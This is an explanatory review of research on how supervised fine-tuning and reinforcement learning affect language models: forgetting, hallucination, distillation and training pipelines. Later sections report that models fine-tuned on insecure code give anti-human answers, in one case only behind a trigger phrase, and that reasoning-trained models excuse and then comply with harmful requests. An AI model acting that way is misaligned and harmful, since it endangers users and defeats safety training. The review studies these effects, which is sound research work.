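SFT can change a model's behaviour even on tasks its training data does not cover. One of Huan and colleagues' models could no longer write a resignation email after SFT on mathematics data that contained nothing about emails. Researchers call this loss of an earlier ability forgetting.

### Forgetting after SFT and after RL

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, each on one of three tasks: following checkable constraints (IFEval), answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), or playing the number game Countdown. They tested each model on the other two tasks, MATH and two safety tests. For SFT, a larger Llama model wrote the training responses. For RL, they used GRPO, a common method that compares several of the model's own responses to the same prompt. The table shows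 percentage points gained on the trained task and the average change on the others.

| Model and trained task | SFT, gain | SFT, change elsewhere | RL, gain | RL, change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | −27.8 | 18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | −38.5 | 14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | −36.4 | 60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | −5.6 | 17.0 | −0.2 |
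| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | −14.6 | 8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | −29.2 | 29.2 | +0.3 |

After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary requests, fell from 41.6 per cent to zero. The Countdown demonstrations contained no written reasoning, so the model may have started answering everything with a short equation, much as Hewitt and colleagues' chess model answered everything with a chess game.

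In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different settings, because a single training run can make a method look worse than it is. They compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new task and keeping existing abilities. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. As performance on the new task improved, scores on six unrelated benchmarks stayed almost level with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off after SFT on chemistry.

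### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained model, and the average runs over prompts from the new task. This is convenient, because a developer can measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

To test this thoroughly, the researchers used a very small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. The new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Suppose the picture shows a 4, and the network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. It can become fully correct by dropping the odd digits and raising each even one to 0.2, or by giving 0 all the probability, as one of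 the SFT datasets taught it to do. The KL divergence from the starting network, KL(π ‖ π₀), is 0.11 for the first solution and 1.71 for the second.

The first solution is the one that rejection sampling gives. If p is the model's distribution, keeping only correct responses produces

q(y) = p(y) / p(correct)

for each correct response y, and zero for the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution with only correct responses is closer to p. RL with a right-or-wrong reward moves towards this distribution at each step, while SFT moves towards whatever the demonstrator happened to write.

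The KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71 per cent in the language models. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58 per cent in the small network. The researchers also built SFT labels that were correct and as close as possible to the starting network's predictions. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, so the loss function itself did not cause the forgetting.

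Another experiment tested whether on-policy data or learning from wrong responses accounts for the reduced forgetting. An on-policy RL method that reinforced correct responses and ignored wrong ones caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while an off-policy method that used wrong responses behaved like SFT. Chen and colleagues likewise found that RL usually needed no explicit KL penalty to avoid forgetting, though the penalty helped Llama models trained on IFEval.

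Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simulation. When the simulated model had two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, forward KL, which SFT minimizes, took probability away from the old curve, while reverse KL mostly shifted the new one. When the model was a single curve that had to move, forward KL caused less forgetting than reverse KL, as one might expect, because it pushes a model to cover everything in the data. Reverse KL also caused forgetting in the two-curve model when the researchers placed the new task far from anything the model already did.

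The KL explanation of forgetting is incomplete. The proof that RL ends at the closest solution assumes a family of models that does not generally include neural networks. The proof also uses KL(π ‖ π₀), while the proposed predictor of forgetting is KL(π₀ ‖ π), although both predicted forgetting well in the small network. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52.

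They also ran SFT on correct responses sampled from the starting model, which by the argument above come from the fully correct distribution closest to that model. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after RL, and its KL divergence from the starting model was nearly ten times as large. The model changed this much even though its training data were close to the starting model, so the size and number of the updates must matter as well as their target.

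### How much of it is the learning rate?

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that the learning rate explains much of the forgetting. They repeated part of Chen and colleagues' study, then lowered the learning rate and batch size. Each table cell shows the gain on the trained task, followed by the average change on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and trained task | SFT, original settings | SFT, lower settings | RL |
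|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the first row, a 33-point drop disappears and the model learns more. The "original" learning rate for the 8-billion-parameter model is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues took 0.00005 from the earlier study's published code, but that study's appendix gives 0.000005. The rerun produced a similar amount of forgetting to the original, which suggests that the code is right.

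Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate themselves and found that the model learned less, even with more epochs. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports the same problem. The smaller batches may explain the difference. Over the same two epochs, batches of 16 instead of 128 give the model eight times as many updates, each small.

RL still has an advantage in the smaller model. On-policy training, which uses the model's own responses, also did better when Joshi and colleagues taught a Qwen model to answer questions from the American bar exam. SFT raised the exam score by 23.3 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 9.9, while an on-policy method raised the exam score by 26.7 and lowered the others by 5.4. On chemistry, which Shenfeld and colleagues had also used, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 elsewhere. Choosing the settings with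 the highest chemistry score added 2.2 points but lowered scores elsewhere by another 7.1. Two studies of the same task could therefore report different amounts of forgetting because one chose the settings that maximized the task score.

A lower test score after SFT does not always mean that the model has lost knowledge. After SFT on tool use at a high learning rate, the Qwen model's IFEval score fell from 73.3 to 40.1 per cent, while its MMLU score fell only from 71.8 to 70.5. Large losses were generally more common on tests where the model has to write a response than on tests that compare the probabilities of fixed options. As with the yes-or-no questions in Huan and colleagues' study, part of the damage is probably to how the model answers, but it is unlikely to be only that. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training,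 on a scale where 1 means the arrangement did not change. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

Most other ways to limit forgetting make the necessary change to the model smaller or slower. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the current loss, so the model takes smaller steps on text it predicts badly. Yu and colleagues describe a method that gives more weight to examples that are already easy for the model, and others that penalise or cap the KL divergence. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends including a small share of the specialised text in pretraining. A model trained this way began fine-tuning with a lower loss, needed less adjustment and forgot less. These remedies are not yet routine, and *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still reports an average drop of 33.2 points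 in general abilities after ordinary SFT.

### Facts the model did not know

SFT can also make a model worse at recalling facts it knows. One possible cause, which Gudibande and colleagues warned of, is that unfamiliar facts in the demonstrations teach the model to guess.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, using questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. They first asked the base model each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they collected its most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of these answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

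The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs the model had memorised everything, and the unknown examples did clear harm. A simple equation fitted the results well:

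accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole dataset, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6 per cent. Once it has also learned the unknown half, its score should fall to 36.4 per cent.

Training on unknown facts alone gave the worst results. On questions the base model had always answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6 per cent if training stopped early but 55.8 per cent if it continued to the end, even though none of the training examples contradicted those answers. Training on facts that the base model got right some of the time gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for training only on the best-known facts.

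Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people to control exactly what a model had seen. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. When every training example about one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half, and it did worse on real questions from outside the dataset. Mixing in known facts about the same attribute reduced this damage considerably. A small number of unfamiliar facts did more harm when they made up a whole category than when the same number were mixed with familiar ones.

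The changes inside the models are consistent with guessing. Models trained on unknown facts attended less to the person's name when producing the answer and relied more on the surrounding words. Training on a few known facts near the end restored this attention and much of the accuracy. The harm also spread more readily to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. These results are good evidence that attention and accuracy are linked, although some other change could have affected both.

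### Refusing harmful requests

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that training on long chains of thought improved reasoning in several subjects but weakened refusals. The researchers gave each model a standard set of harmful requests, and another model judged the responses. Qwen3-14B-Base gave fully harmful responses to 20.0 per cent of the requests before SFT, 23.3 per cent after SFT on mathematics solutions without chains of thought, and 53.7 per cent after SFT on the same problems and final solutions with the chains included. Two other base models changed in the same direction.

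The training data contained nothing harmful, so the researchers suspect that the long reasoning chains taught the model to persist through obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse. In many responses, the model described the request as dangerous, gave an excuse for answering, such as an educational purpose, and then complied. A search for typical phrases found such excuses in 6.3 per cent of the base model's responses, 31.0 per cent after training without chains and 67.3 per cent after training with them.

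That explanation remains a hypothesis. Training without chains made excuses five times as common but barely raised the rate of harmful responses, so the excuses alone cannot be the cause. The judging may also favour the base model, since a vague or incomplete answer counts as less harmful than a thorough one, and long-chain training makes answers more thorough. The models tested were base models with no safety training, so the effect on a finished product might be larger or smaller.

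### Narrow data and broad misconduct

Harmful training data can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without disclosing the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or anti-human answers, such as that AI should rule over people, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is a fairer estimate because the eight questions were chosen to show the effect.

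In the control experiments, a model trained on secure code showed no such change, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Insecure code alone was not sufficient either. When the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, the assistant's code was equally insecure, but the model hardly ever gave misaligned answers elsewhere. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant. It also differs from the loss of refusals, because the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests.

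One leading explanation is that pretraining gives the model representations of many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on narrow data makes a bad character's representation more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI supported this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where they identified an internal feature associated with morally bad characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the feature made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in a fine-tuned model. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the misalignment.

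This does not explain why the model fails to learn to be harmful only in code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) address that question in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They could produce a model that was harmful only in the trained subject, but they had to add a KL penalty on changes to its outputs in other subjects. The general solution, being harmful across subjects, reached a lower loss for a weight change of the same size and was more robust when they perturbed the weights. These differences may help explain why ordinary training produces the general solution.

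### Why some changes spread

Dispositions learned through SFT may seem to carry over to other tasks, while skills do not. A disposition here is a tendency to choose one existing behaviour over another, such as guessing instead of admitting ignorance. A skill is the ability to work something out, such as the product of two longer numbers.

A plausible explanation for the difference, though it is conjecture, is that a change can spread to prompts outside the training data whenever the general version is easier to learn than the restricted one. The loss does not penalize this spread because it is computed only on the training data. The model can already guess or persist on any prompt, so doing either more often requires no new information about each one. A longer multiplication requires the right digits at every step, which a general shift in tendency cannot provide.

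If this is right, training examples that show where a behaviour should stop ought to keep it from spreading. Several results are consistent with this. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present, and its answers to other questions were misaligned only when the prompt included the trigger. Training on known facts about an attribute limited the harm from training on unknown ones. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, varying the rules in the prompt stopped models from applying the old rule everywhere.

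Other results blur the distinction between skills and dispositions. Training on Countdown raised scores in graduate-level science, so a disposition to check and backtrack can look like a new skill in a capable model. Dang and colleagues found that harm spreads to similarly worded prompts, which suggests that some changes depend on surface features of the prompt and have little to do with character or habit. A direct test would teach the same model a skill and a disposition with datasets of equal size, then measure how much of each carries over as prompts become less like the training data.

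## Training on the model's own outputs

In many of the comparisons so far, RL handled new rules and longer problems better than SFT and damaged fewer earlier abilities. A model's own responses cannot contain facts from outside the model, so it may seem odd that training on them works so well. In RL with verifiable rewards, the check supplies the missing information, such as the known answer to a problem. In RL from human feedback, however, the score comes from a reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. Developers could train the language model directly on those comparisons, as DPO does, without sampling any responses.

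### Checking can be easier than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asked why it helps to train a language model using a reward model rather than directly. They first proved that it shouldn't help in an idealised case where the two models can express exactly the same preferences and training finds the best version of each. Both methods then produce the same language model.

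They proved a related result for SFT. Suppose a method makes demonstrations more probable and the model's own samples less probable. On average, the second part does nothing:

E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ_y π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The gradient of log π(y), averaged over responses y that the model π produces, is zero because their probabilities always add up to 1. A model can therefore learn from its own samples only if a score separates the good ones from the bad.

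Training on the model's own outputs did help in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained small models to summarise online posts, using DPO for both the offline and online versions so that the optimiser could not explain any difference. The offline version trained on human comparisons of summaries. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The researchers considered five explanations for the gap and found evidence that none was sufficient on its own.

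| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The model's own samples are valuable in themselves | The reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons, so they add no human judgements |
| Offline training lets the model drift too far from its starting point | Both versions had the same penalty for drifting |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely raised the win rate |
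| Reward models can use more varied data | Online training still helped when one model had written all the summaries in the comparisons |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar text, which this does not explain |

Their own explanation is that a good response is often easier to recognise than to write. In a maze, for example, a few examples are enough to learn that a valid path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk through the maze, a model has to know the right direction in every cell. If training finds a simple checker first, RL only has to search among the models that do well by some simple checker, a much smaller set than all possible models.

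If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this with two-word summaries, which are nearly as easy to write as to judge, and online training gained only about 1 point. In another test, they scored summaries by word overlap with a human reference, so a perfect checker would need to know the reference and could copy it, and online training gained nothing.

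Both results fit the theory, but they also have simpler explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement, and a reward model without access to the reference may rank summaries badly. Swamy and colleagues also doubted that training models to recover from their own mistakes helps, because a language model cannot delete text. This objection is weaker for reasoning models, which can write a correction and continue from it.

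### SFT as a distorted form of RL

SFT can be rewritten in the same mathematical form as RL, which gives another view of how the two differ. In RL, the average update is E[r(y) · ∇ log π(y)], where r(y) is the reward for the model's own response y. The SFT update for a demonstration y* is just ∇ log π(y*). To express this as an average over the model's own responses, we have to divide by the probability of producing each one:

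∇ log π(y*) = E[ (1(y = y*) / π(y)) · ∇ log π(y) ]

SFT is therefore equivalent to RL with a reward of 1/p for reproducing the demonstration exactly and zero for any other response, where p is the probability the model gives the demonstration. The same holds for a single token. The reward is 2 if the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gives 0.01.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes unstable training and poor generalisation to this weight. But a reward of 100 does not make the update 100 times as large, because the model would produce that token only once in 100 attempts. The two factors cancel, leaving a gradient of −0.99 on the token's logit. The weight does show how SFT differs from RL with a reward of 1, which would change this logit a hundred times less on average.

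Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels the weight by multiplying each token's loss by its probability:

L_DFT = − Σₜ [pₜ] · log pₜ

The brackets mean that training treats this factor as a constant. The update is then the same as when maximising the sum of the probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the demonstrated token's logit.

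| Token's probability | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

SFT makes the largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, while DFT almost ignores these and focuses on tokens that are already fairly likely. DFT still trains on demonstrations, so it doesn't remove exposure bias.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath. The next table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

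| Model | Before training (%) | SFT (%) | DFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

DFT also did better than SFT on programming. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model scored 62.2 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, before fine-tuning, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT. The smallest Qwen model averaged 35.4 per cent after DFT on its own correct solutions, compared with 24.0 after SFT on such solutions and 32.0 after RL.

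Ordinary SFT on NuminaMath is a weak baseline for DFT, because training on NuminaMath's solutions also lowered scores in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. Better data can matter more than the choice of loss. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 90.0 per cent on MATH-500 after ordinary SFT on DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought. With DFT on NuminaMath, the same model scored 68.2 per cent, though with a shorter limit on its responses.

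With DFT, the model learns less from tokens that are improbable but correct. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised a model's score from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.01, DFT hardly changes that probability. The least probable tokens in the mathematics data were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which a model can safely neglect, but probability alone does not distinguish these from a difficult step. Yu and colleagues describe later methods that also consider entropy, the model's overall uncertainty. One gives more weight to an improbable token where the model was confident of something else, since this is more likely to reflect a real error by the model than an arbitrary choice of wording.

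### The student writes and the teacher scores

DFT changes the weights on somebody else's text. On-policy distillation lets the student write the text and has a teacher model score every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a simple version:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt, and the software records the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher processes the finished response in one pass and computes its own probability for each of the same tokens.
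3. Each token receives the reward log p_teacher − log p_student.
4. An RL update makes tokens with a positive reward more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

Suppose the student writes "23 − 20 = 4" in the cafeteria problem. If it gave the 4 a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is log(0.01/0.5) = −3.9. The student then writes "4 + 6 = 10". Given the earlier mistake, 10 is the right sum, so the teacher might give it 0.95 and the student 0.9, for a reward of +0.05. These rewards penalise the mistake but not the steps that follow correctly from it. RL with a right-or-wrong reward would penalise the whole response without locating the error. If the teacher gives a higher probability to correcting the 4 than to continuing, the student also learns from that, as a learner does in DAgger.

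Training on this reward minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), at each position, averaged over the student's responses. The version above uses only the token the student chose. A developer can also compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. This gives a more precise signal, but *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that moving and storing all the probabilities takes substantial communication and memory. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) explains that, with this full comparison, the developer can choose the direction of the KL divergence separately from which model generates the text.

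| Method | Who writes the response | Signal | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | Every token | Writing the demonstrations, which developers can reuse |
| RL with verifiable rewards | The model being trained | One score per response | Many complete attempts at each problem |
| On-policy distillation | The model being trained | Every token | Attempts, which can be partial, and one teacher pass over each |

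The richer signal can greatly reduce the computation needed. Thinking Machines Lab cites these figures from Qwen3's developers for an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from a teacher's responses.

| | No further training | RL | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (%) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | Not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |

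In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, SFT on 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60 per cent on the 2024 AIME, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70. Extrapolating from the SFT trend, the lab estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70 per cent, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation. The upper figure includes the computation the teacher uses to write the demonstrations. The estimate is uncertain because nobody trained the 2-million-prompt model. The initial SFT stage also used more computation than the distillation that followed, even without counting the teacher's share.

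These figures also leave out the compute used to train the teacher. In another experiment, the lab trained a model by RL and then distilled it back into the base model it came from. Distillation reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 updates, whereas RL had taken 70. But the lab still had to run RL first to discover what the student learned. The same was true of Hou and colleagues' experiments with SFT on an RL model's rollouts.

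On-policy distillation also depends on the student already being able to write something useful. If it never attempts the teacher's method, there is no good attempt to reward. SFT can first make new kinds of response probable. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that minimising the reverse KL divergence also makes the student's responses less varied and gives an unstable signal where the teacher is uncertain.

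### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that receives extra information, such as a verified solution. The student receives only the problem and writes a response. The copy receives the problem, the solution and the response so far, and computes its probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's, without changing the copy in that step. The new information comes from the solution, as it did from the hints in STaR, but here the model learns from it at every token.

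The extra information can also describe a style of behaviour. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the code-editor company Cursor used this method for its Composer 2.5 model. Cursor put a hint about the desired behaviour in the prompt of one copy of the model and trained the other copy to behave the same way without the hint. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that the same kind of training, with no reward for correct answers, shortened a Qwen3.5 model's reasoning while preserving its performance.

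Self-distillation can fail because the teacher copy is given information that the student lacks. If the copy is given the answer 9, it may assign "9" a high probability before any working, and a student that imitates this learns to guess. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that matching such a teacher is an ill-posed goal, which can leak the hidden information into the student's responses and make long training runs unstable. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that the method made five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models worse on long chains of thought. This limitation is serious because a signal for every token would be most useful in long reasoning.

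An earlier version of the model can also serve as the teacher to restore abilities that fine-tuning has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its IFEval score fell from 85 to 79. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, using general chat prompts, then raised the IFEval score to 83 and the company score to 41.

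Plain SFT on a model's own samples did not preserve its abilities in the same way. When the lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on responses the model had written itself, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. By the equation at the start of this section, the average update should be zero. But any single batch differs a little from the average, so the model drifts, and the saved responses no longer represent what it would write. On-policy distillation avoids this by sampling new responses during training and comparing them with a fixed teacher.

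### Preparing a model for RL

Most developers use SFT to prepare a model for RL. The SFT model with the highest score may not be the best starting point. Suppose one model always solves three of ten problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each of the ten 30 per cent of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 30 per cent. GRPO, the RL method that compares several attempts at the same problem, gets no training signal from the first model, because its attempts at each problem all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts per problem, the second model produces both successes and failures about 94 per cent of the time. Its pass@64 is almost 100 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the first model.

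Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether higher scores after SFT lead to higher scores after RL. They used hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and more than a million GPU hours. They varied the SFT data and the number of epochs, applied the same RL afterwards, and averaged scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. More epochs often raised the score after SFT without improving the score after RL. For Mistral NeMo 12B, the SFT score improved for up to four epochs, but the score after RL stopped improving after two. Training on the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores quickly but led to worse models after RL.

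The table shows how well different measurements taken before RL predicted the ranking of models after RL. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

| Measurement after SFT | Llama 3 8B, different training lengths and amounts of data | Mistral NeMo 12B, same | Llama 3 8B, different datasets | Mistral NeMo 12B, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loss on held-out demonstrations | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
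| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Ordinary accuracy therefore predicted performance after RL fairly well, but pass@64 predicted it much better. The last two columns omit loss because losses on different datasets are not comparable. The correlations also exclude Qwen3-4B, whose results after RL were similar whichever SFT data it had received, and sometimes worse than without SFT. A better way to choose among SFT checkpoints would be of little use for such a model.

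Training on varied demonstrations might increase the number of problems on which a model gets mixed results. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), an OLMo 3 model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7 per cent of test problems, compared with 46.9 per cent for one trained on similar solutions, though it solved slightly fewer overall. The test had only 64 problems, so this is a difference of five.

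Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theoretical reason to look beyond the average loss. Their "coverage" is a property of the model, namely whether it gives enough probability to good responses, and is different from dataset coverage. They measure how often it fails to do so:

Cov_N = P[ data(y|x) / model(y|x) ≥ N ]

The probability is over responses y drawn from the data, and a lower value is better. If a correct method has a probability of 0.2 in the data and 0.001 under the model, the ratio is 200, so the method counts as missing when N is 100 but not when N is 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that this measure determines how well a model can do when it makes about N attempts and a checker picks the best. They also say that RL is thought to need some form of coverage.

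The average loss can differ greatly from coverage. Suppose one response in a thousand uses a rare method that the model never produces. The forward KL divergence is then infinite, although the model misses only 0.1 per cent of responses. In the researchers' experiments on a graph problem, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' good results with held-out loss, but it suggests that loss is not always a reliable guide. The theory mainly concerns pretraining and assumes that the data contain good responses to the task.

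### Bugs behind the comparisons

Some researchers have combined SFT and RL in a single stage, for example by adding a teacher's solutions to the model's own attempts. Many reported better results than SFT followed by RL, but Limozin and colleagues traced much of this advantage to faulty SFT in the baselines.

One fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, DeepSpeed splits a batch into smaller pieces and is supposed to add up their gradients. In one common configuration, only the gradients from the first piece reached the optimiser, so the model learned from a fraction of its data. The other fault was that some programs averaged the loss within each piece and then across pieces, so a piece with 100 response tokens counted as much as one with 10,000. Correcting both faults raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0 per cent, and nearly all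 of the gain came from the DeepSpeed fix. Training with separate software that didn't have the DeepSpeed fault gave 53.8 per cent.

With SFT working properly, the usual sequence did better in mathematics than all five combined methods in the comparison.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best combined method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

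The gap is larger for Llama, probably because it started with less mathematical knowledge. After SFT, Llama began RL with about 60 per cent of the possible reward, whereas the two combined methods that Limozin and colleagues reran started near zero and never passed 30 per cent. With only 50 RL steps after SFT instead of 500, the Qwen model still scored 55.6 per cent and used less computation than either combined method. On three tests outside mathematics, one combined method still led slightly, with 62.5 per cent compared with 59.9.

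Nobody tried combined training on a model that had already had proper SFT, so the study doesn't show that combined training is useless. The study also could not confirm the SFT settings behind every earlier result. The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024 and affected several popular programs, so other studies from this period may also have underestimated SFT.

### The place of SFT in current training

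Recent technical reports still begin post-training with SFT, but they differ on how much it should teach. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training two experts, one for agent tasks and reasoning and one for alignment. Each went through a short SFT stage to learn response formats and tool-use syntax, followed by RL. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes SFT on demonstrations from several agent programs, but in some domains the model gains most of its expertise afterwards, from teachers that score its own attempts.

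Other developers give SFT a broader role. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), SFT covers the full range of reasoning and agent tasks the model is meant to perform. RL follows, and then SFT and RL together produce twelve specialist models. *InfiX-V1* (2026) uses SFT to build separate models for general tasks, general agents and coding agents before applying RL.

Training for Beam, Solar Open 2 and InfiX-V1 ends with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which merges specialist models into one. The student model answers a prompt, and the specialist for that subject scores each token. Hugging Face reports similar stages for DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and explains that skills from one stage of RL tend to deteriorate during the next. Training specialists separately avoids this, but merging them is also difficult. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), scores from the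 instruction-following teacher varied 2.3 to 4.4 times as widely as the scores overall, so the student could learn too much from one teacher and too little from another.

The order of SFT and RL can also vary. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that first learned from a teacher's text and token probabilities, then alternated between short SFT stages and RL. After SFT, its developers averaged the model's weights with its pre-SFT weights to keep some of what it had learned from RL.

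*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts on-policy distillation between SFT and RL, and limits SFT to about one epoch on each dataset to keep the model's responses varied. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that training longer on fewer examples can be a better use of the same computation. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half as many examples gave better models than one epoch on the full set, both after SFT and after RL.
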